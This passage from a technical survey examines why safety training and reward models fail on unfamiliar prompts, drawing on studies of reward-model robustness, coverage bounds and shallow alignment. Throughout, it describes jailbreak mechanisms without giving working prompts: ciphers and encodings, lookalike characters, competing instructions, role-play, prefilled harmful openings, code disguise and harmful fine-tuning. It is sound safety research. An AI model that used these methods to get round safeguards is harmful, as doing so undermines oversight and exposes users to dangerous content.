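A reward model with 8% accuracy prefers the harmful reply in 92% of pairs. The ordinary benchmark can't be used to predict this failure, because all five models score about equally well on plain requests. Model size doesn't predict it either. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model kept most of its accuracy while the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter GRM model fell sharply, and the worst result came from a 70-billion-parameter model.

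Prompt shift can therefore be far more damaging than the translation experiment suggests. A jailbreak template changes what kind of answer the prompt seems to call for, and a reward model that has learned to reward following instructions may then give the refusal a lower score. This error changes the gap between the refusal's score and the compliant answer's, so it doesn't cancel when the two are compared, as a constant added to both would.

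### Changes in wording

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations, including the jailbreak templates, paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant text, and characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. They tested ten leading reward models. Seven output a score, and the other three are language models that read both answers and name the better one.

Paraphrasing both the prompt and the answers lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 91% to 75%. Replacing characters with lookalikes, which a human reader would barely notice, lowered it from 90% to 59%. Encoding the prompt in a simple letter-substitution cipher, while leaving the answers in plain English, lowered the accuracy of GRM-Llama3-8B from 92% to 28%. Among the models that produce scores, the one with the best original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so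 the top model on the benchmark may not be the most reliable one for a developer to choose.

Some of these losses may be overstated. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and although Wu and colleagues checked a small number by hand, they can't guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning. If the rewriting made a preferred answer worse, the reward model would be correct to rank it lower. The cipher and jailbreak results don't have this problem, because the answers stayed the same.

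The two studies seem to disagree about safety. Zang and colleagues found reward models steady on mathematics and code but fragile on safety, whether the right response was to refuse or to help. Wu and colleagues trained their own standard reward model, and across all the transformations its accuracy on safety pairs fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, its smallest loss in any category. Its largest loss, about 21 points, was in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

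The two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different transformations. Wu and colleagues included several aimed at mathematics and code, such as labelling correct lines of a program as bad. Under paraphrasing alone, their standard model lost 11.8 points on safety, compared with 5.0 on ordinary chat and 6.6 on difficult chat. A single "robustness" figure therefore depends heavily on which transformations the testers included, but the paraphrasing results from both studies suggest that safety is a weak area.

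Zang and colleagues repeated the safety audit on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. More reward models showed significant losses of confidence than on their original test set, and the losses were larger.

### Changes in language

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and filtered out the poor ones. Nine of the ten best reward models were less accurate on the translated safety pairs than on the English originals. The average drop was about 6 points and the largest was nearly 12.

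Across all categories, language models that read both answers and named the better one lost about 3 points on average. Reward models that output a score lost more than 8, as did models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities serve as the score. Accuracy also varied by language. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which outputs a score, was 79.8% accurate overall in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, so the three European languages in the early baseline were among the easier ones.

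Accuracy doesn't measure every error a reward model can make. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that eight evaluators gave to the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The evaluators were four reward models and four language models prompted to give marks out of five. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. English got the lowest average score.

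Shifts in score between languages cause problems for anyone who uses a reward model as a filter and accepts every answer above a fixed score. On safety pairs, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had a pair accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one example, the worse of two answers to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. The model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, so a test of pair accuracy would not have detected the problem.

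Separate thresholds for each language would help, but then the filter has to identify the language. Zhou and colleagues tried this with prompts that mixed English and Hindi. A standard identification tool labelled 44% of them as English, and the acceptance rate rose to 75% instead of staying at the intended 50%.

The researchers found that evaluators tended to give higher scores to text they were less certain about, which may partly explain why unfamiliar languages got higher scores. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability the underlying language model gave the answer. Uncertainty didn't account for the whole effect, because the language still predicted the score after they controlled for it. Translation quality may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark's translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues say they came from Google Translate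 with human checking.

This bias probably affects RLHF less than it affects filters. If every answer to a Ukrainian prompt scores 8 points too high, the shared 8 points cancel out in the exact solution to the RLHF objective. The bias matters if the policy can change the language of its answer, because switching to a language that is scored too high could raise the reward. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a policy to test it. They also translated prompts and answers together, so their scores don't show how much switching only the answer's language would change the reward.

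Research on multilingual reward models is still sparse, and *mR3* (2025), a project to build reward models for many languages, describes it as "highly limited". The tests above also use translated English prompts, which have the same limits in tests as in training data.

### Training reward models to cope better

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to train the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Their training data contains a human quality rating s for each answer y to a prompt x. A language model writes a paraphrase ỹ of each answer, and the developer minimises:

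$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big]$$

The first term makes the score match the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase, and α, which they set to 10, determines how much that matters. For comparison, they also trained a model that simply treated the paraphrases as extra rated answers. These are the results on safety pairs:

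| Training method | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 points |
| Penalty for scoring paraphrases differently | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 points |

For safety, the penalty cuts the drop in accuracy by more than a third, but it also lowers the starting accuracy by 5.7 points. The standard model is still the most accurate of the three on the transformed pairs. The size of the drop is misleading on its own, because a reward model that guessed at random would show no drop at all.

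In the other three categories, the model with the penalty did do better on transformed pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety was different because their training data had no explicit safety examples. But they admit that it had no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and reasoning still improved, so the explanation isn't fully convincing. Paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials, so they paraphrased only the answers, which means the method doesn't directly address prompt shift.

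Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for the reward model's own mistakes and train on those. Their method, REFORM, works like this:

1. Train one policy to give answers of the kind people prefer, and another to give answers of the kind they reject.
2. Let the good policy write an answer, choosing at each step from its five most likely next tokens the one that most lowers the reward model's score, with some allowance for fluency. This produces good answers with bad scores.
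3. Do the reverse with the bad policy, to produce bad answers with good scores.
4. Keep the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

They applied this to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model already did best, because earlier work had found that such pairs influence training the most. The search added about 10% to the data. Anthropic's red-team comparisons grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM, an earlier augmentation method, needed 340,296.

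In one serious mistake, the prompt asked for help with a cyberattack on a financial institution, and both answers in the original pair complied. The reward model scored them at 3.3 and 2.1, but scored a refusal with garbled capital letters at −1.2. The garbling deserves some penalty, but a reward model for safety shouldn't score that refusal below both harmful answers. The original pair also gave the model no refusal to learn from on that prompt.

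REFORM made the reward model more robust on average to four changes in answers: padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalising harmful words. Capitalisation was a partial exception, with slightly worse results. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, but with 512 test pairs in each set, these small differences could be due to chance. The reward model had to be trained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing model on the mistakes alone, its BeaverTails accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

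*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains on safety. Its method, Crome, adds two kinds of answer pairs to the training data. In the first, a language model rewrites an answer to improve or damage one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or polish. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, this directly trains the reward model to take the prompt into account.

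With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 69.3% to 84.1%. On a reconstruction of reWordBench, it raised average accuracy across all categories from 61.5% to 69.8%. But on held-out pairs from the same collection as the training data, the ordinary reward model got 74.6% and Crome 74.0%, so tests on familiar data alone would not have shown Crome's advantage.

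Some of the gain could come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stronger model that wrote the extra examples. Srivastava and colleagues checked this by having a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, write the examples for a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly. Safety accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 87.1% when Gemini wrote the examples and 76.1% for the ordinary model in the same test, so most of the gain remained. Still, all three remedies change answers or re-pair them with existing questions, and none adds new kinds of dangerous request. Domain-invariant reward models, which aim to use only features that hold across domains, address the gap in prompts more directly.

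### How a scoring error reaches the chatbot

During optimisation, the policy learns to favour answers that the reward model scores highly on the policy prompts, even when those scores are wrong. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, a 2-point lead for refusing raised the refusal rate from 10% to 45% with β = 1. If the request is unfamiliar and the reward model scores compliance 2 points higher instead, RLHF lowers the refusal rate from 10% to 1.5%, making the chatbot less safe on that request.

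Calibration matters because a reward model's errors do more harm when it is confident in them. If it wrongly prefers compliance with 60% confidence, the refusal rate falls from 10% to about 7%. At 98% confidence, the rate falls to 0.2%. Pair accuracy treats these errors as the same. LeVine and colleagues found that confidence fell too slowly when answers were only moderately unfamiliar, as they are likely to be when a policy starts to move away from the reference policy. Anthropic has also found its preference model poorly calibrated on agentic dilemmas, in which a chatbot has to decide what to do as well as what to say.

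Optimising for reward also selects for the reward model's errors. Srivastava and colleagues showed this on harmful prompts from WildGuard's test set. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one to return. The model itself doesn't change, so N controls only how strongly the system selects for reward.

| Answers to choose from | Harmful response rate, ordinary reward model | Harmful response rate, Crome |
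|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 39.4% |

The rate of harmful answers rose as the reward model had more answers to choose from. If it judged safety well, the rate would have fallen, because it would have been more likely to find a safe answer. Refusals of harmless prompts fell over the same range, from 7.4% to 5.8% with the ordinary reward model, so both results fit a general preference for compliance. Crome slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't reverse it, despite being much more accurate on safety pairs.

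Accuracy may also be a poor guide to what happens in full RLHF. Zang and colleagues took ten of their reward models and trained two policies with each, one on clean chat prompts and one with altered prompts and answer styles. GPT-5 then judged which policy gave better answers. The more a reward model's confidence had degraded in the audit, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in pair accuracy did not correlate significantly with the result. Ten reward models are a small sample and the task was general chat, so the experiment needs repeating on safety prompts. Still, the result suggests that developers should measure confidence as well as accuracy.

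These errors reach the policy through the prompts used in optimisation. If a developer adds a new kind of prompt to the policy set without collecting comparisons for it, the outcome depends on how well the reward model generalises. The jailbreak results show that the reward model can be nearly perfect or almost always wrong. If a kind of prompt appears in neither the comparisons nor the policy set, the reward model never scores answers to it and nobody corrects them. The chatbot's behaviour on those prompts depends on what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, and on how far its training on other prompts carries over.

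## Why does a gap in coverage lead to unsafe answers?

A low failure rate on training prompts limits how high the failure rate can be after release, but this limit is usually too loose to be useful for kinds of prompt that were rare or absent in training. The chatbot's behaviour on those prompts depends on what else its training happened to teach it.

### What a low training error guarantees

Let p(x) be a prompt type's share of training, q(x) its share of deployment, and e(x) the failure rate on it. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives:

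$$\sum_x q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,e(x)\;\le\; C\sum_x p(x)\,e(x),\qquad C=\max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The deployment error is therefore at most C times the training error, where C is the largest coverage ratio of any type. In the earlier example with two prompt types, C is 20 and the training error is 0.13%, so the deployment error can't exceed 2.6%. It would reach that limit only if every training failure came from the most underweighted type. The actual deployment error was lower, at 0.70%, because over three quarters of the training failures came from familiar prompts.

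If an attacker sends only the rare type of prompt, C rises to 1,000 and the limit becomes 130%, which rules out nothing. To guarantee that this attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time, the developer would need a training error of 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000 prompts. If a type is absent from training, C is infinite and even a training error of zero guarantees nothing.

If training omits some prompt types, the developer can still calculate a limit by computing C for the types that training includes and counting every other prompt as a failure. If absent types make up 1% of deployment prompts, this adds one percentage point to the limit, which may be acceptable for ordinary users. It doesn't help against an attacker, who can choose to send only absent types.

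### Accurate reward models and bad policies

The bound above applies to a fixed model, but RLHF changes the policy in ways that favour the reward model's errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) examines when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. It defines a policy's regret as the gap between the best possible average reward and the policy's own, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible, so a perfect policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit.

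If the data gives every pair of prompt and answer some weight, a small enough average error ε makes it safe. But the required ε is proportional to the share of the rarest pair. If that share is one in a million and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, ε has to be below about 0.00000007 of the range of the reward. The other factors in the formula can only lower this limit.

With a fixed ε, low average error no longer guarantees a safe policy. If a bad policy's prompts and answers make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can overrate those answers, be exactly right about everything else, and still have an average error below ε. Optimisation then selects the bad policy. A chatbot's harmful answers can come in many languages, formats and styles, and the comparisons will contain very few in any one odd style. If ε is 1% and there are more than 100 such non-overlapping styles, at least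 one must make up less than 1% of the data, so no data distribution is safe.

The version proved for RLHF with the KL penalty holds whatever prompts the developer trains on. It requires only that every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Perfect coverage of prompts would therefore not be enough for a guarantee, because the gap is in the coverage of answers.

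Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, an answer with a probability of one in a million under the reference model reaches 50% if the reward model mistakenly scores it 13.8β points above the alternatives. That is a large error of about 14 points when β = 1, but only 1.4 points when β = 0.1. In both cases, the answer would appear in about two of every million comparisons for that prompt, so the error would hardly affect the reward model's training loss.

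These worst-case results prove that a dangerous reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The post summarising the paper calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are too immature for high-stakes use. That seems right, because the theorems rule out a general guarantee but nobody can calculate a chatbot's failure rate from them.

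### Covering features instead of prompts

Density ratios treat each type of prompt as unrelated to the others, which is too pessimistic if a new type is made of familiar parts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, work out a condition that allows for this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

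Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and the answer, and θ is the list of weights. Training has to find good weights from n prompts.

If the features of the possible answers vary in every direction across the training prompts, training on enough prompts will recover the true weights exactly, with high probability. Li and colleagues think real collections of prompts are too narrow to meet this condition. Their weaker condition, feature coverage, splits the features of any prompt and answer into a combination of the variation that training contains and a remainder. The largest remainder must shrink at least as fast as 1/n as the number of prompts, n, grows. If it does, the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many prompts roughly halve the gap.

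When the training prompts don't span the features, training cannot identify the true weights. It adjusts weights only along directions in which the training features vary. Along any other direction, the weights stay where they started. This does no harm as long as the features of deployment prompts don't vary in that direction either. If they do, the remainder stays large however many prompts of the same kinds the developer adds, and the guarantee fails.

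Feature coverage can hold even for a type of prompt that is absent from training, where the density ratio is infinite. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect safety training to generalise. But Li and colleagues assume that the true reward for every training answer is known, which leaves out the reward model and its errors, and they tested the theory only on small simulated problems. They also warn that using such guarantees in safety-critical settings could lead people to underestimate errors. Developers have no agreed list of the features that matter, so they can't directly check whether feature coverage holds.

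### When two explanations fit the same data

Suppose a reward model uses two features of a request, harmful meaning and familiar harmful wording, and scores refusing above complying by the sum of the weights on whichever features are present. If the two features always occur together in the training data, the comparisons can determine the sum of their weights, say 4, but not the individual weights.

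| Weight on meaning | Weight on wording | Prefers refusal: both features | Prefers refusal: harmful meaning, unfamiliar wording | Prefers refusal: harmless meaning, familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 98% |

All three reward models have the same loss on every training pair and would score equally on any test set drawn from the same source, but they lead to very different chatbots. If the reference policy refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and β = 1, then after RLHF the chatbot refuses harmful requests with unfamiliar wording 86%, 45% or 10% of the time, depending on the row. As the last column shows, a reward model that relies on wording also causes over-refusal, because it penalises helpful answers to harmless questions that contain alarming words.

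The data doesn't determine the weights, so they depend on the training algorithm. If both weights start at zero and the two features are equally strong signals, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, divides the total evenly between them. If the wording signal is three times as strong, wording contributes nine times as much as meaning, because a stronger feature receives larger adjustments and has more effect per unit of weight. Meaning then contributes only 0.4 of the 4 points. On a harmful request with unfamiliar wording, the reward model prefers refusal with 60% probability, and the chatbot refuses 14% of the time.

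Comparisons in which meaning and wording vary independently would correct this division, but a million more of the old kind would leave it unchanged. Real prompts have many more features, and some of them increase the reward for compliance. Ignoring the harmful meaning can't fully explain why several of the reward models in the earlier jailbreak-template tests scored well below 50%. The templates must also have increased the reward for compliance.

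### Five accounts of how the chatbot fails

Researchers have also tried to explain the failures from the chatbot's behaviour. Their accounts overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Account | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | The model's abilities extend to a kind of prompt that its safety training doesn't reach | The model fails only on prompts it can understand, and training on that kind of prompt helps |
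| Competing objectives | The pull towards following instructions outweighs the pull towards refusing | Failures occur even on familiar prompts, and disappear when the conflict does |
| Shallow safety training | Training changes mainly the first few words of an answer | Once a harmful answer has begun, the model tends to continue it |
| Return to the pretraining prior | Safety training has taught the model nothing relevant, so it behaves as it did after pretraining | Failure rates approach those of the pretrained model |
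| Suppression without removal | Training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves the ability to produce them | Harmful answers return after many attempts or a little retraining |

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced the first two accounts in *Jailbroken* (2023). They tested three chatbots on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When they sent the requests plainly, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% and Claude v1.3 to none.

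Wei and colleagues tested mismatched generalization by disguising the request and the answer with a standard text encoding. The harmful response rate rose to 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. It was only 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, because it mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. Greater ability made the chatbot less safe on these prompts, as mismatched generalization predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem, since safety training has to expand along with the model's abilities.

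*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested competing objectives by adding harmless-looking instructions that were hard to follow while refusing. One such instruction led GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a similar instruction that didn't conflict with refusing. For another pair, the rates were 25% and 0%. The two instructions in each pair made about equally strange prompts, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Each rate is based on 32 requests, so one answer changes it by about 3 percentage points, and both gaps are larger than that.

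For every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked against both GPT-4 and Claude, even though developers had already used such requests in safety training. This is still a coverage gap, because an attack changes the whole prompt and puts a familiar request in an unfamiliar context. Claude refused under every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role-play, so coverage can prevent failures even where objectives compete. Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play, as we would expect if its reward model relied on wording or format.

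Still, competing objectives can cause failures even where coverage is perfect. Suppose a prompt is in the training set and the reward model correctly scores refusal 4 points higher than compliance, but the reference policy refuses only 0.1% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective refuses just 5% of the time. Collecting more prompts of this kind wouldn't change that. The developer would have to increase the reward for refusing or weaken the KL penalty, which is there partly to preserve useful behaviour. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about InstructGPT, whose training objective rewards staying close to earlier behaviour as well as scoring well on the reward model.

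### Safety training that changes only the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mostly at the first few tokens of an answer. They compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL divergence between the versions was high at the start of the answer and much lower later.

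They also showed that starting an answer with the opening words of a refusal can greatly reduce harmful answers, even in a model with no safety training. The pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they began its answer with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For pretrained Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Models learn in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get good results just by making such openings more likely.

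The same shortcut can also lead safety-trained models to give harmful answers. When an answer already contained the opening tokens of a harmful reply, the models' harmful response rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of those tokens grew. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that refusal is strong at the start of an answer but collapses once a harmful answer is under way.

Safety training rarely covers answers that begin harmfully and then stop. In supervised fine-tuning, people write answers that refuse from the start, and they have no reason to write one that begins harmfully. In RLHF, the policy learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal on the training prompts, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model almost never penalises it for failing to recover from one.

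*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation for why safety training mostly affects the start of a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the adjustment to the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 95%. A pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a low probability but finds the rest fairly predictable, so most of the learning happens at the start. The paper proves this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that later tokens are nearly certain. The measured probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the theorem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The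 Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the claim to RLHF and gives a different reason, that the training signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through longer chains of computation.

Shallow training makes prompt shift more dangerous because the model has only one good chance to refuse, at the start of its answer. Suppose an unfamiliar prompt lowers the probability of a refusal opening from 99% to 60%. If the model never stops itself after a harmful opening, it answers harmfully 40% of the time. If it had a 10% chance of stopping at each of 20 later points, it would complete a harmful answer about 5% of the time.

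This shallowness isn't inevitable, and two results fit the view that it comes from the choice of training data and method. Kumar and colleagues changed the order of the training examples in DPO and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, average suppression rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. The changes from training spread across the assessment and peak near the decision.

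### What remains from pretraining

RLHF leaves the refusal rate unchanged on prompts where the reward model scores refusal and compliance equally. If supervised fine-tuning taught nothing relevant either, the model should behave roughly as it did after pretraining. Qi and colleagues' results indicate how unsafe that would be. Their pretrained models answered most plain harmful requests harmfully, while the safety-trained versions did so at most about 2% of the time. A failure rate well above the pretrained model's on the same prompts would need another explanation, such as a reward model that scores compliance above refusal. Much of the direct evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour comes from Anthropic's experiments with chatbots that use tools.

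Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among things a model can already do. On this view, safety training makes refusals more likely without removing the ability to produce harmful content. In their test, combining familiar attack techniques raised the attack success rate on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%. Mismatched generalization would explain this result equally well, because the model may have been trained on each technique but not on the combination. The studies they cite for their claim about reinforcement learning concern reasoning tasks, not safety.

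RLHF can make a harmful answer less likely, but no finite reward can reduce its probability to zero. If the reference policy complies with a request 90% of the time and the reward model scores refusal 10 points higher, a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1 gives a compliance rate of 0.04%, or about 400 harmful answers in a million attempts. Retraining experiments also suggest that the ability to give harmful answers survives safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Six steps are very unlikely to have taught the model everything it needed to give those answers, so it must already have had most of the ability.

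Preference training seems to reorganise how a model produces harmful text, as well as making that text less likely. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that models depend on when they write harmful answers. Setting the parameters they found, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even with refusal disabled, and left most other abilities largely intact. They could not separate harmful generation from other abilities nearly as well in pretrained models. In checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared at the DPO stage. The harmful knowledge survives, however, since fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers.

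### Do models recognise harm that they fail to refuse?

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and complied anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers try to find out by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They train a linear probe, a classifier that separates hidden states with one straight boundary, or they find the direction from the average hidden state for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones.

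*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for harm and for refusal in models' hidden states. When a model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction looked more like those for other harmful requests. By the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer, it looked more like those for requests the model accepts.

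A further experiment supports the distinction between the harm and refusal directions. The researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm while pushing its hidden states along one of the two directions. Pushing along the harm direction changed its answer from no to yes, but pushing along the refusal direction generally didn't, even though it makes models refuse. A model can therefore have information that a request is harmful and still not refuse it.

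Models can fail to refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar languages even when their activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, 78.9% in less common ones and 43.9% in the rarest group. Yet a "harm direction" in the models' activations, computed from the common languages, still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases.

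The harmful prompts in rare languages had lower harm scores, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. When Aziz and colleagues artificially increased the harm signal, refusals often returned, though rare languages needed a larger increase and the models still answered some requests. They interpret this as a calibration problem, in which the model has the information but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

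Refusal rates in other languages suggest that safety can also carry well beyond the training prompts. Safety training happens mostly in English, yet the refusal rate in languages such as Thai and Hebrew was 78.9%, much higher than a density ratio could guarantee. Gemma 2 still refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the rarest languages. Pretraining gives a model representations that partly work across languages, and safety training can attach refusal to them. The same may apply across subjects, since Orgad and colleagues found that removing the parameters behind malware answers also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

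Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute the conclusion that the representation of harm stays intact. They point out that the harmless prompts in such tests usually look nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe can separate them by style. They trained probes on English prompts and applied them to nine other languages. One test used ordinary harmless instructions, and the other used XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar words. These are some of their AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance:

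| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The problem of meaning and wording arises again here, because a probe that detects either one will pass the easy test and only the hard test can distinguish them. Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, since Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation quality but Vietnamese lost only 0.019. The number of tokens a language needs per word may explain part of it, but nine languages are too few to separate the causes. Balani and Panda's description of the data is also muddled, since it calls both halves of XSTest safe. Even so, the results weaken the claim that models fully recognise harm in the rarest languages,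 though the two studies mostly agree on languages like Hindi.

Probes can also fail under distribution shift. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained a probe on the hidden states of a small Gemma model to detect malicious prompts. The probe was 99.6% accurate on prompts from the same source as its training data, but only 34.2% and 29.5% accurate on two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts. A probe may succeed by detecting style rather than malicious intent, and its failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. Experiments that change the hidden states and observe the effect, like those of Zhao and colleagues, are therefore stronger evidence than classification scores.

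Most recent evidence still suggests that models often recognize harmful prompts without refusing them. *Minionese* (2026), another multilingual study, reports that harm was detectable in all but the rarest languages, but the refusal signal was usually too weak to trigger a refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, tested 200 harmful prompts. For 62 of them, the hidden states indicated danger partway through the network, but the model gave a harmful answer. Skipping layers may have caused some of those failures, so the rate may not apply to models that use every layer.

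Jailbreaks work in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of attack on open models. Assigning the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewording the request suppressed only the harm signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. An account based only on harm recognition or only on refusal would therefore miss some of these failures.

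In all three cases the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, though more weakly for the code disguise. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found that harm becomes easier to detect in the hidden states as a harmful answer continues. This fits the evidence on shallow safety training, because the signal returns after the point at which the model learned to refuse. Chua and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both before and during the answer, and the average success rate of attacks on the model fell by a factor of 4.7. Their training also included ordinary refusal examples, so linking the two signals may not explain the whole drop.

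## Which kinds of unfamiliar prompt does safety training fail on?

The failure rate depends heavily on how a prompt differs from the ones in training. Testers can reword a harmful request, ask about a harm that training left out, switch languages, or change the format. Ordinary users might make any of these changes by accident, and attackers try them deliberately until one works.

### Harmful requests in other words

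Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, started from 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of misuse. For each request they had language models write about 1,000 paraphrases and, separately, about 1,000 more varied questions on the same subject. They didn't ask for questions that would trick a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. These are the results for the varied questions:

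| Model | Original request, asked once | At least 1 question in 1,000 succeeds | At least 10 succeed | At least 100 succeed | Average successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 2% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 13% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% | 89% | 53% | 123 |

GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to at least one version of 89 of the 100 requests, but it answered more than 96% of the individual questions safely. The 96% figure is closer to what a person who asks once would see, and the 89% figure is closer to what a very persistent person would see.

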